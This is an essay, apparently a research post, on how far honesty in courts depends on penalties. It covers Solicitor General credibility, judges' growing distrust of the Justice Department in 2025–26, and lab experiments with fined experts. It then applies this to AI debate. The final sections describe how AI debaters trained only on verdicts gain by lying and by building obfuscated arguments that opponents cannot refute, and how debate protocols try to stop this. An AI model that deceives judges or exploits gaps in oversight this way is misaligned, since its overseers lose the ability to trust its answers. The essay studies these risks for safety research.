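The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government at the Supreme Court, is the ultimate repeat player there. Galanter draws on 1971 work by the political scientist Robert Scigliano, who thought the office had earned credit with the justices by holding back most of the government's possible appeals, doing competent work, and sometimes showing independence from the president. Justices and clerks were commonly said to turn to the government's brief first when they wanted to find the main issues in a complicated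 case.

Scigliano's figures show how much of the government's success case selection could explain. The Solicitor General approved appeals in only a tenth of the defeats that the government could have taken to the Court, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. But the government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, hardly more than the two-thirds that appellants won in general. Its advantage was larger in cases that others appealed, where it won 56% of the time in 1964–66, when the side defending a lower court's decision usually won about a third. The government had not chosen those appeals, although it could have settled weak cases earlier.

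In 1998 McGuire found that the Solicitor General's advantage largely disappeared when the office's opponents had equally experienced lawyers. Skill could explain this, but so could trust, if the justices had come to trust private specialists just as much. The clearest sign of special treatment is that the Court lets the Solicitor General, and almost nobody else, argue orally on behalf of someone who is not a party to the case (Covert and Wang, 2021, *The Loudest Voice at the Supreme Court*). The office's defenders have long argued that it uses this privilege to pursue justice, and the Court could withdraw the privilege.

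### Two corrections that came years late

In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court decided when judges should postpone a deportation while an immigrant appeals. The Solicitor General's office had assured the justices that the government helped people return if they won their appeals after deportation. Chief Justice Roberts relied on this in explaining why deportation during an appeal was not necessarily irreparable. Immigration groups then sued for the government emails behind the assurance. In an April 2012 letter, the office told the Court that the government had not had a reliable policy of the kind the office had described.

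The delay was longer in *Demore v. Kim* (2003), which upheld the detention without bail hearings of certain immigrants with criminal convictions. The Court relied on government statistics in reasoning that detention was usually brief and lasted about five months even when the immigrant appealed. In August 2016 the Solicitor General's office told the Court that the figures were wrong and that detention in cases with an appeal had averaged 382 days.

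Nobody has shown that either error was a deliberate lie, and the letters suggest that the office thought its credibility worth protecting. But opponents could not easily have caught either error at the time, because the facts were in the government's own files. The government also kept both favourable rulings. Even if the Court trusted the government's lawyers less afterwards, it continued to give them special treatment.

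### The presumption of regularity

The law itself gives the federal government another form of trust, one that private parties do not get. Under the presumption of regularity, judges assume that officials have carried out their duties properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Gavoor and Platt, in *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity*, call it an imprecise principle that federal courts apply in varying ways.

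Andrew Mergen, who spent 33 years as a Justice Department lawyer, explains how courts defer to agencies in Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for 'deference doctrine'* (2025). Suppose an agency approves a rocket base and somebody challenges the decision. The agency sends the court a record of the documents it considered, and the judge assumes the record is complete. A challenger who thinks something is missing must offer some evidence before the court will look further. This presumption saves time but lowers the chance of exposing a false record.

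Mergen distinguishes the presumption from a particular lawyer's credibility with a judge, though he considers them related. A new government lawyer benefits from both on her first day, because earlier government lawyers built up the credibility and the courts created the presumption.

### How judges reacted in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent test of this trust began with the second Trump administration in January 2025. By mid-September 2025, *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), a study by the online law journal Just Security, had counted over 35 cases in which courts distrusted the government's information or representations. The count passed 40 in October and 60 by 20 November. By March 2026 it had reached 90, according to Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*.

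The study includes only conduct that came to a court's direct attention. It counts disobedience of court orders separately and leaves out judges' complaints about which people the department chose to prosecute. It does include cases in which judges thought the government was hiding its real reasons for a policy, and these make up more than a third of the headings in the November list. The person a judge disbelieved was often an agency official or a witness, so the 90 cases are not a count of dishonest lawyers.

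In July 2026, ProPublica used a narrower test, counting only cases in which judges explicitly mentioned the presumption. Its reporters found more than 40 among the hundreds they reviewed in which judges had criticized Justice Department lawyers. About half came from districts, including Washington, Maryland and Virginia, where judges nominated by Democratic presidents hear many of the challenges to the administration. Neither count measures how often judges still believed the government. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the department, concedes that most judges still accepted the department's assertions at face value.

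The details of individual cases are stronger evidence than the totals. In April 2026 a Justice Department lawyer told a federal judge that a Rhode Island hospital had stopped responding to a demand for transgender patients' records. Schwartz reports in *Losing trust in Justice Dept., judges call out its lawyers' behavior* (2026) that emails showed the hospital's lawyers had stayed in close touch. Mary McElroy, a Trump-appointed federal judge in Rhode Island, called the government's account "misleading, if not utterly false". She blocked the subpoena and referred the lawyers for possible discipline. The department insisted that it had not misrepresented anything.

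Other judges changed what they would accept as proof. Christine O'Hearn, a federal judge in New Jersey, said she would no longer accept the government's factual statements unless someone with personal knowledge made them under oath. Perjury law covers sworn statements but not a lawyer's unsworn word. In a case about mass layoffs at the Department of Education, a judge didn't believe the aim was efficiency, since officials had publicly described a plan to shut the department down. The judge ordered the government to complete its record and allowed the challengers to gather limited evidence of the real reason. Judges have also been less willing to give government lawyers extra time. These measures raise e because they make future false statements easier to catch.

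Some judges have gone beyond withdrawing trust. Bloomberg Government's *Under Trump, DOJ Makes Errors in Court, Testing Judges' Patience* (2026) describes a Manhattan case in which government lawyers had argued for months that a memo from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) authorized arrests at immigration courts. In March 2026 they told the judge this was not ICE's position. The judge ordered them to preserve their internal messages, and the immigrants' lawyers said they would seek sanctions. In Rhode Island, judges appointed an outside lawyer to investigate a senior government attorney who had withheld information about a migrant.

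The Supreme Court's position is less clear. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which concerned the president's power to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the Solicitor General asked the justices to presume that the president had acted properly. Chief Justice Roberts replied for the majority that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* reads this as supporting the sceptical lower courts, but also offers a narrower reading in which the Court required only a serious reason for removal. The justices have not ruled directly on the presumption since January 2025, and they have repeatedly allowed the administration's policies to continue while lawsuits proceed.

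### The department's answer

The department denies that its lawyers are dishonest. One spokesperson told ProPublica that they represent the country "with integrity", and another called attacks on their professionalism "outrageous and unjustified". Its officials have accused "rogue" and "activist" judges of abusing their authority. Its responses in individual cases have varied more. It apologized in one Rhode Island case, denied any intent to mislead in a Chicago case, and blamed an ICE lawyer for the mistake in the Manhattan case.

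Some judges' criticism has been overturned on review. Zia Faruqui, a magistrate judge in Washington who wrote the often-quoted line "trust, but verify is in", objected when prosecutors obtained an indictment from a local grand jury after a federal one had refused. The chief judge reversed him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Judges Scold DOJ Lawyers Over Courtroom Conduct in 2025* (2025). That dispute concerned procedure rather than the accuracy of what prosecutors had said, whereas McElroy's finding rested on emails that contradicted the government's account.

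A more recent correction depended on someone being able to contradict the government. In October 2026 prosecutors sought a warrant to search the home of Ilhan Omar, a member of Congress. They told the judge that the House of Representatives' lawyer, Matthew Berry, agreed with them that a constitutional privilege did not protect a member's home. *When Judges Can No Longer Trust The Justice Department* (Vance, 2026), a commentary by a critic of the administration, recounts that Berry called the statement "categorically false" after another judge unsealed the papers in November. Within hours the department conceded that he had taken no position, apologized and described the error as a misunderstanding, but agents had already searched the home.

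### Why the department's reputation was not enough

Mergen says judges and clerks often used to tell him they read the government's brief first because they expected it to be truthful. He fears that distrust from politically charged cases will spread to the department's many routine ones. With so many cases, the department as a whole has an enormous R, but its individual lawyers bear only a small part of that loss, as in Gilson and Mnookin's account of law firms. A lawyer who expects to leave soon bears even less. The department lost about a quarter of its attorneys in 2025, according to an analysis by Justice Connection, an organization for former employees that has criticized the administration.

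The Justice Department is also poorly protected against pressure from its client. Gilson and Mnookin argue that a large firm can refuse to cheat because no one client matters too much. They cite an accounting firm whose biggest audit client provided only 0.5% of its revenue. The department's lawyers have one client, the federal government, and cannot replace it. In a February 2025 memo, then Attorney General Pam Bondi directed them to defend the president's policies "vigorously". A former department lawyer told Bloomberg that the memo made some colleagues wary of pressing agencies about whether their information was accurate.

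Lawyers can even be punished for honesty. Erez Reuveni, a Justice Department lawyer, admitted in court in 2025 that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake. The department put him on leave and then fired him. Reuveni later filed a whistleblower complaint, which a Democratic congressman cites in a letter to the Acting Attorney General (Raskin, 2026). Reuveni alleged in it that Emil Bove, then a senior official, had told colleagues they might need to ignore court orders. Bove, now a federal judge, has denied advising anyone to disobey a court order.

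In the base example, with R at 38, the expected loss from lying was about 14 and the gain was 9. If the lawyer is certain to lose more than about 5 by telling the truth, perhaps because her boss will pass her over for promotion, lying becomes the better choice again. She then has to weigh the judge's distrust against her employer's displeasure, which comes sooner and falls on her personally. Bar discipline could give her another reason to be honest, which is partly why the dispute over who disciplines government lawyers matters.

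Some of the false statements were unintentional. Experienced lawyers left just as immigrants filed many petitions against their detention, and the remaining staff had to rely on hurried information from agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security. In one case the government's papers listed a 2009 marijuana conviction for a detainee who would have been four years old at the time. Fear of losing judges' trust can still lead an office to check its facts, but only if it has enough staff to do so.

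Sobel's model offers a less innocent explanation for some of the conduct. An administration holds office for a few years and inherits trust that earlier governments built up. If its leaders care much more about winning now than about how judges treat their successors, it can be rational for them to use up that trust. The public evidence does not show that anyone made this calculation. Either way, the loss of trust may hurt later administrations, since judges who have learned to check the government's claims may keep doing so.

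## How much honesty depends on penalties

In a laboratory experiment with two opposed experts, a one-dollar fine made the experts about 40 percentage points more likely to tell the truth. Correcting their lies without fining them had no clear effect. Penalties can therefore make opponents more honest, but it is harder to tell how much honesty in real courts depends on penalties. Prosecutions and disbarments are rare, and many people tell the truth even when nobody could punish them for lying.

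### The argument, step by step

The case for thinking that courts rely on outside penalties has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some lies would improve an advocate's chance of winning.
2. Opponents cannot expose all of these lies before the verdict.
3. Outside penalties deter many of the lies that would otherwise pay.
4. So without outside penalties, advocates would lie more.

The government's mistaken detention figures in *Demore v. Kim* support premise 1, because they helped the government win and a deliberate lie would have worked just as well. *Lnu v. Blanche* supports premise 2, because the government's lawyers failed to notice two invented cases. Opponents are even less likely to catch a lie about something only the liar knows, such as what Jones remembers of the traffic light.

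Premise 3 is the contested one. It could mean that penalties make advocates somewhat more honest than competition and conscience already do, or that there would be little honesty without penalties. The first, weaker claim is enough for the conclusion, but how much more advocates would lie without penalties depends on which claim is closer to the truth.

### When advocates can hide facts but not invent them

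*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) makes the strongest theoretical case against needing penalties. It examines whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its model the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it.

Suppose that the only evidence about the crossing is a set of genuine photographs, and that both sides have copies. Any photograph that hurts Jones helps Smith, so one of them always wants to show it. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the general point that the truth will come out if, in every possible situation, some party wants it known. A sophisticated judge may not even need Smith. If she knows that Jones has photographs and what he wants to prove, she can treat his failure to produce them as a sign that they show a red light. Competition matters more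 when the judge is less shrewd or less well informed. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can be enough to protect such a judge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, though it is not enough in general.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) reaches a similar result for opponents who choose which tests to run but cannot alter the findings. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone reveals everything. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

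These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that both sides have the facts, which fails if only Jones's lawyer knows about the passer-by. The second is that nobody can lie, which rules out Jones's false testimony from the start. This second assumption may itself depend on outside penalties, since courts can treat most photographs and business records as genuine partly because forging them is a crime.

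### When lying is free

The economist Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with the theory of cheap talk, which Crawford and Sobel pioneered in 1982.

Suppose a juror hears from two experts on the colour of the light. She knows that one wants her to get it right and the other wants her to get it wrong, but she can't tell which is which. If the friendly expert always told the truth, the hostile one would always say the opposite. She would hear "red" from one and "green" from the other, and would learn nothing from either. The theory therefore predicts that she will ignore them both. But if she ignores them, the experts have nothing to gain from lying or from telling the truth, so they might do either.

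Milgrom and Roberts and the cheap-talk theorists seem to disagree about competition because they make different assumptions about lying. Both assumptions apply to parts of a trial. A signed contract is hard to fake, but little deters a lawyer from lying in a closing argument unless a judge or licensing authority punishes it.

### When bigger lies cost more

Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, study an intermediate case. Two parties know how much damage one of them has suffered, and an arbiter sets the award. Either party can exaggerate, but larger exaggerations cost more, for example because an expert witness charges more to support a less plausible figure. The cost is κ times the square of the exaggeration, so a higher κ makes lying more expensive.

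Suppose true damages are $100,000 and κ is 0.05, with amounts measured in thousands of dollars. If only the plaintiff testifies, he exaggerates by 1/(2κ) = 10, or $10,000, because claiming another $1,000 beyond that would cost him more than $1,000 to support. He asks for $110,000, and the arbiter, who expects the exaggeration, subtracts $10,000 and awards the true amount. The plaintiff has spent $5,000 on a lie that fooled nobody, but he could not have done better by being honest, because the arbiter would have subtracted $10,000 from a claim of $100,000 too.

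If the arbiter makes both parties testify, each exaggerates half as much as a party testifying alone would. This is because the arbiter averages the two accounts, so an extra $1,000 on the claim moves the award by only $500. If the plaintiff asks for $105,000 and the defendant admits to $95,000, the average is the correct $100,000. If κ falls by half, every exaggeration doubles.

In this model, the cost of lying keeps testimony informative but doesn't make it true. To correct for the lies, the arbiter must know how large that cost is. If she thinks κ is 0.05 when it is 0.025, a plaintiff testifying alone will ask for $120,000 and she will award him $110,000. A real judge rarely knows the cost for a particular witness, which is one reason to prefer honest testimony to lies that a clever judge can correct.

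Wrong decisions become possible when the judge must choose between two outcomes instead of setting an amount. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, finds that somebody misreports in every equilibrium of this game. In the equilibria he considers plausible, both sides always tell the truth when the facts strongly favour one outcome, but sometimes lie when the case is close. He also shows that an inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge directs the gathering of evidence, can then be more informative than a contest between the parties.

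A second advocate may therefore help only if that advocate also has a lot to lose by lying. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares a single biased source with two opposed ones. The second source can challenge the first, but it can also add lies of its own. In the outcomes the paper compares, the second source makes the listener better off once that source has enough to lose by misreporting. The paper concludes that "plurality and accountability are complements". If that applies to trials, an opponent is a poor substitute for penalties because opponents work best when they face penalties themselves.

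### Two experts and a one-dollar fine

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested some of these predictions on 324 students. The students answered two-choice maths problems from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They had 60 seconds per problem, earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a problem blank. Some students worked alone. The others first heard from two fellow students, whom the experimenters had picked at random and shown the correct answer.

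One of these experts was friendly and earned 50 cents for each listener who got the answer right but lost 50 cents for each who got it wrong. The hostile expert's pay was the reverse. Both could name either answer, and the listeners knew they had one of each kind but not which was which. The experimenters picked new experts for each problem and kept everyone anonymous behind partitions, so nobody could build or lose a reputation.

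In some rounds the experimenters fined any expert who lied. In others they checked the experts' answers, either every time or on the roll of a die, and replaced false ones with the truth before the listeners heard them. Sometimes they also fined the experts they caught. In the last set of rounds, the experts could argue with each other.

The table gives changes in percentage points. It compares truth-telling with the rate in rounds where the experts simply named an answer, and correct answers with the rate for students working alone.

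| Rule | Experts telling the truth | Listeners answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Experts name an answer, nothing else | (baseline) | +14 (not significant) |
| $15 fine for every lie | +44 | +56 |
| $5 fine for every lie | +45 | +50 |
| $1 fine for every lie | +41 | +51 |
| Every lie corrected, no fine | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
| Every lie corrected, $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
| 50% chance of correction, no fine | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
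| 50% chance of correction, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Experts exchange reasons, no fine | −11 (not significant) | +44 |

The $15 fine was bound to work. The hostile expert earned $1 for each listener who switched from the right answer to the wrong one, and there were usually 11 listeners, so a lie could gain at most $11. It is more surprising that the $1 fine worked, because it should deter only lies that would sway at most one listener. Some hostile experts may have expected to fool nobody, either because the problem was easy or because they thought the listeners would ignore them. Others may have disliked paying a fine for lying more than losing the same dollar in some other way.

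The three fines did not differ significantly in their effect on truth-telling, but their effects could still differ widely, because the estimate for the $1 fine could plausibly lie anywhere between 15 and 67 points. On one measure of the listeners' decisions, the $15 fine worked better than the $5 fine.

*When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?* (Boudreau, 2007) gives the raw counts from a smaller version of the experiment with 144 students. The hostile expert told the truth in 3 of 12 trials without a penalty, 11 of 12 with the $15 fine, and all 12 when correction was certain and there was also a $2 charge.

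### Why correction alone did so little

Boudreau and McCubbins compare their checks to cross-examination, but the experimenters replaced false answers silently. Listeners never learned that an expert had lied, so they had no reason to trust that expert less. In the earlier inequality, h is how much a liar's chance of winning falls when the lie is exposed, and here it was zero. An expert caught lying ended up where an honest one would have been, so a hostile expert had nothing to lose by lying.

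A lie that a lawyer exposes in front of the jury can lose the whole case. The experiment shows that correction without consequences doesn't deter lying, but exposure may still deter it when the listener sees the exposure and holds it against the liar. Premise 2 still holds, but the experiment probably understates how much honesty a good cross-examiner can produce without help from prosecutors or the bar.

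### What competition achieved by itself

Boudreau and McCubbins write in their summary that competition alone improved listeners' decisions when the experts merely named an answer, but in their discussion of the results they write that it tended not to. The two accounts differ because, across all such rounds, listeners gave significantly more correct answers than students working alone, but their gain in earnings fell just short of significance. The 14-point figure in the table seems to come from an analysis that separates out the rounds in which both experts told the truth. In those rounds, listeners were about 37 points more likely to be right.

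Listeners apparently assumed that if the two experts agreed, both were telling the truth. Cheap-talk theory doesn't justify this, but the assumption was nearly always correct, because both experts lied in the same round only twice. Much of the benefit of competition without penalties therefore came from hostile experts who told the truth when, in theory, they had no reason to.

### Arguing without penalties

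The rounds in which experts exchanged reasons are the hardest to explain with the dependence argument. Each expert had up to three turns to defend an answer and reply to the other, choosing from a list of good and bad reasons or writing new ones. The listeners then read a transcript. The friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile expert always lied, so their answers always conflicted. The listeners were still 44 percentage points more likely to be right than students working alone. Charging the experts $1 a turn hardly changed this.

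So a listener can reach the truth without honest advocates. The hostile experts may have faced no penalty for lying, but when they gave a bad reason for a false answer, attentive listeners had something to check. Argument improved the verdict without reducing the lying, so the finding doesn't support the hope that debate will make debaters honest.

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same experiments to examine who benefited and on which problems. They called a problem hard if fewer than half of the students working alone had solved it. The figures are estimated earnings per problem. One is slightly above the 50-cent maximum because it comes from a statistical model.

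| Rule | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 29¢ | 2¢ |
| Experts name an answer, nothing else | 25¢ | 13¢ |
| Experts exchange reasons, no fine | 45¢ | 12¢ |
| 50% chance of correction, no fine | 50¢ | −9¢ |
| $1 fine for every lie | 44¢ | 36¢ |
| $15 fine for every lie | 53¢ | 40¢ |

On easy problems, exchanging reasons helped about as much as a $1 fine. On hard problems, it helped no more than hearing the answers alone, while the fine helped three times as much. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that on hard problems the listeners could not follow the reasons, or that the experts only accused each other of lying. The loss of 9 cents suggests that listeners could even end up worse off than if they had heard nobody.

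Listeners' skill mattered less than difficulty. When the experts only named an answer, listeners with high SAT scores earned 19 cents a problem and the rest earned 7 cents. Exchanging reasons raised these figures to 34 and 27 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the $15 fine, the two groups did almost equally well.

This supports the dependence argument where it matters most. Listeners can do without penalties if they can check the reasons for themselves. Otherwise they need some assurance that the speaker is honest, which the fines provided in this experiment. AI debate is meant for questions more like the hard problems than the easy ones. But the students had only a minute to decide and their experts had only three turns each, so a longer and better debate might have helped them more.

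Hard evidence may also help when arguments are difficult to follow. In laboratory games reported in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023), a sender made a two-part claim, only one part of which could be verified. The evidence still helped the receiver.

### Are the penalties too rare to matter?

If perjury charges and disbarments are so rare, it seems unlikely that they keep thousands of witnesses and advocates honest.

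One reply is that an effective threat is seldom carried out. In Boudreau's smaller experiment, one of the 24 statements made under the threat of a $15 fine was a lie, compared with 11 of the 24 made without a penalty. Someone who saw only the list of fines would see just one and might conclude that the penalty hardly mattered.

Punishments may be rare because deterrence works or because authorities neglect to punish lies. Telling which requires knowing how many discovered lies go unpunished. If deterrence works, there should be few lies, and authorities should punish most of those they discover. The Californian figures for prosecutors look more like neglect, because courts found misconduct far more often than the state bar punished it. Not all of that misconduct was dishonest, but the gap is too wide for successful deterrence to explain. Nobody knows how much perjury courts discover, so the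 low number of perjury charges fits either explanation.

A small penalty can be enough, as the $1 fine was, but that fine applied to every lie, and even in the rounds with a 50% chance of correction, a liar was as likely to pay as not. If a lying witness had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being prosecuted, the penalty would have to be $100 to match a certain $1 fine on average, and people may not respond to the average. Boudreau and McCubbins did not test odds this low.

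Mistaken beliefs about the odds of prosecution could account for some of the difference. A witness who thinks one lie in four leads to prosecution will act on that belief, even if the true figure is one in a thousand. The judge's reminder of the oath may lead witnesses to overestimate the risk. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because the experimenters told everyone the rules and quizzed them to make sure they understood.

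Counting prosecutions also leaves out the most common penalties, such as losing a judge's trust or losing a client, which lawyers suffer far more often than disbarment. These penalties do little to restrain a witness who will never return to court. The rarity of prosecutions is therefore a better reason to doubt that perjury law deters lying than to doubt that penalties influence advocates who appear in court regularly.

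### Conscience and professional norms

Advocates may also be honest because they think lying is wrong. Severinov notes that a lie can cause the liar stress or discomfort, and cites research on tax in which some people seem "inherently honest" and pay in full even when cheating would benefit them. In the inequality, this discomfort would count as a further disadvantage of lying, whether or not anybody finds out.

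There is strong evidence that people are often honest even when they can't be punished for lying. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. Typically, people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the researchers could compare the reports with what chance would produce. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have made by lying, whereas they would have taken all of it if penalties were the only source of honesty.

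An oath can strengthen conscience. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played a tax game for money. Ten oaths significantly raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect, so promising alone does not seem to be enough.

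These gains cannot be compared directly with the larger gains of 41 to 45 points from Boudreau and McCubbins's fines. If 8.5 points was nearly half of all evasion, then less than a fifth of the tax was evaded without the oath, and no oath could have produced a gain of 40 points. Hostile experts lied most of the time without a fine, which left far more room for improvement.

An oath's effect also depends on its wording and setting. In *Truth Telling Under Oath*, Jacquemet and colleagues (2019) found that a signed oath halved lying when the instructions explicitly called it lying, but had a weaker effect when they used neutral language. An oath may therefore restrain lawyers less, because they can think of a misleading argument as vigorous representation. Lawyers may also have sworn their oath decades ago, whereas participants in these studies swore just before they had the chance to lie. Witnesses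 also swear just before they speak, but they can be prosecuted for lying, so their behaviour in court cannot show what the oath would achieve alone.

Studies of professional norms are less consistent. *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) found that bank employees cheated more in a coin-tossing game after answering questions about their jobs. *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) did not find this effect among bankers in other countries. A profession can presumably teach its members to be more or less honest, depending on what their colleagues admire.

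Norms and penalties are hard to separate in legal practice because each supports the other. Erez Reuveni, the government lawyer who admitted the mistaken deportation, may have spoken out of principle, but he would also have risked his licence by misleading the judge. Young lawyers learn what counts as dishonest partly from seeing what courts punish. If the penalties disappeared, lawyers trained under them might stay honest for years, and the full effect might appear only in the next generation.

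Conscience clearly keeps a good deal of honesty in place without penalties, which makes the stronger reading of premise 3 implausible. This counts much less against the weaker reading, because the people in the die-rolling studies were reporting on their own behalf, with no opponent and no role to play. Boudreau and McCubbins's hostile experts had the job of making others choose the wrong answer, and the rules let them lie to do it. All of them lied when they could also argue their case.

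## Which of these penalties an AI debater faces

For a debater trained on a verdict-only reward, S and R are both zero. As the base example showed, lying is then the better strategy unless the opponent exposes the lie more than about 43% of the time. If the honest case would win half the time, making every exposed lie lose the debate would lower that threshold only to 37.5%. Honesty therefore depends on how often an opponent can find a lie and prove it to the judge before the debate ends.

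### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The 2018 proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues considered whether this holds in any particular setting an empirical question, but they had a theoretical reason to expect it. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge has no time to count them. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They keep halving, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

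A judge who can do only quick calculations can use this method to settle very hard problems, including who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves. But the proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie.

Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game in which two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, argued about which it was, and could each show the judge one pixel. Players found lying extremely difficult once they knew the game. A liar who explained away a cat's green eye as a blade of grass also had to explain why there was no green above or below it.

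Public argument gives less reason for optimism. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, an online essay, points out that a simple falsehood may take one sentence to state and a short textbook to refute, and that a longer refutation gives the liar more to attack. One reader replied that long arguments deserve less trust anyway, because each extra step can be wrong. The essay's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a skilled enough debater will exploit any gap between what is true and what persuades the judge.

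At OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. *Writeup* reports that the debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand a question, responded with one of their own, or changed what they had meant by an ambiguous word.

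The team responded by making the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time. It also let them cross-examine a copy of the opponent saved just after it made a statement. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answers to fit what came later. No court can do this to a witness, and the team could only approximate it with human debaters, for example by questioning a teammate who had not seen the rest of the debate.

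More recent results with human judges are encouraging but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but did not produce a comparable gain for weaker AI judges in most settings.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Under the OpenAI team's rules, the judge assumed that an argument was sound if the opponent could not point to a flaw. A dishonest debater could exploit this rule with a huge argument that contained one small mistake. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the faulty step with reasonable effort.

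*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the product of two large secret primes. A quick test shows that this number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors efficiently on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten intervals, and says that none of the intervals contains a factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false, and Bob can only guess which.

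If Alice divides each chosen interval into ten again, the chance that Bob is still looking at the interval with the mistake is 1 in 100 after two rounds and 1 in 1,000 after three. When exposure is that unlikely, a lie in the base example gains almost 30 through the verdict. It doesn't help Bob to insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long and correct proof.

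An expert witness who built a calculation like this could still be penalized if someone found the error after the trial, but a debater rewarded only for the verdict could not. Obfuscation is therefore most useful to advocates who face no outside penalty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in the earlier experiments.

### What prover-estimator debate proves

Their answer is a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she is right, she gains in proportion to his error and he loses the same amount. A human judge decides the last round.

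In the example with ten intervals, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice can't find the false claim either, whichever one she picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little by hiding the flaw. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can break its answer into suitable subclaims. They also prove that, for every dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power keeps the prover's average reward close to what its share of correct answers would earn. Together, these results imply that a prover trained to equilibrium answers nearly all questions correctly.

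The most restrictive of the assumptions behind these results is stability. Small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose Alice argues that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, her conclusion holds even if a few studies are bad, but if only 50 out of 99 do, one bad study overturns it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so instability can make it miss true answers but does not make it accept false ones.

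The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim it relies on, and the final human judgments must be right. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so some lies can still succeed. It also depends on training finding the right equilibrium, in which the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator then finds the best response to it.

Describing the computing power as "comparable" can also be misleading. The proof's upper limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier version of the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

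Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remove some of these limits in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Under their protocol, honesty is the best strategy on each question, whatever the other debater does. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he challenges one of her subclaims, picked at random with carefully chosen odds. If she claims that two-thirds of the studies support her when no more than half do, at least a quarter of the studies she counts in her favour must be wrong or misdescribed, so one random check catches her at least 25% of the time.

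That is below the 43% needed in the base example, but two checks raise it to about 44%. The amount of checking needed grows quickly with the depth of the argument. If Alice's claims go three levels deep and each level is equally sensitive, one run of the debate may catch her only once in 64 times, and it takes 36 runs to pass 43%. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such problems if it can only ask for human judgments and can't use anything about how people reach them.

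### Penalty by penalty

Even the best of these protocols raises only e, the chance of exposure during the debate. The table shows whether a debater trained only on verdicts also faces some version of the penalties that lawyers and witnesses face.

| Human penalty | Does the debater's identity persist? | Does anyone check after the verdict? | Can the checker impose a cost? | Does the cost change behaviour? |
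|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury prosecution | Partly: the model remains, slightly altered by each update | Not as part of training | Only the developer can, by adding a penalty or retraining | Retraining does; a threat may not |
| Duty of candor | Yes: every copy can receive the same rules | No: the opponent and judge enforce them during the debate | Yes, if the judge marks down exposed deception | Yes for exposed falsehoods, much less for silence and misleading truths |
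| Bar discipline | Yes, if the developer records which version said what | Only if the developer audits old debates | Yes: the developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw the model | Retraining does; withdrawal may only remove the model |
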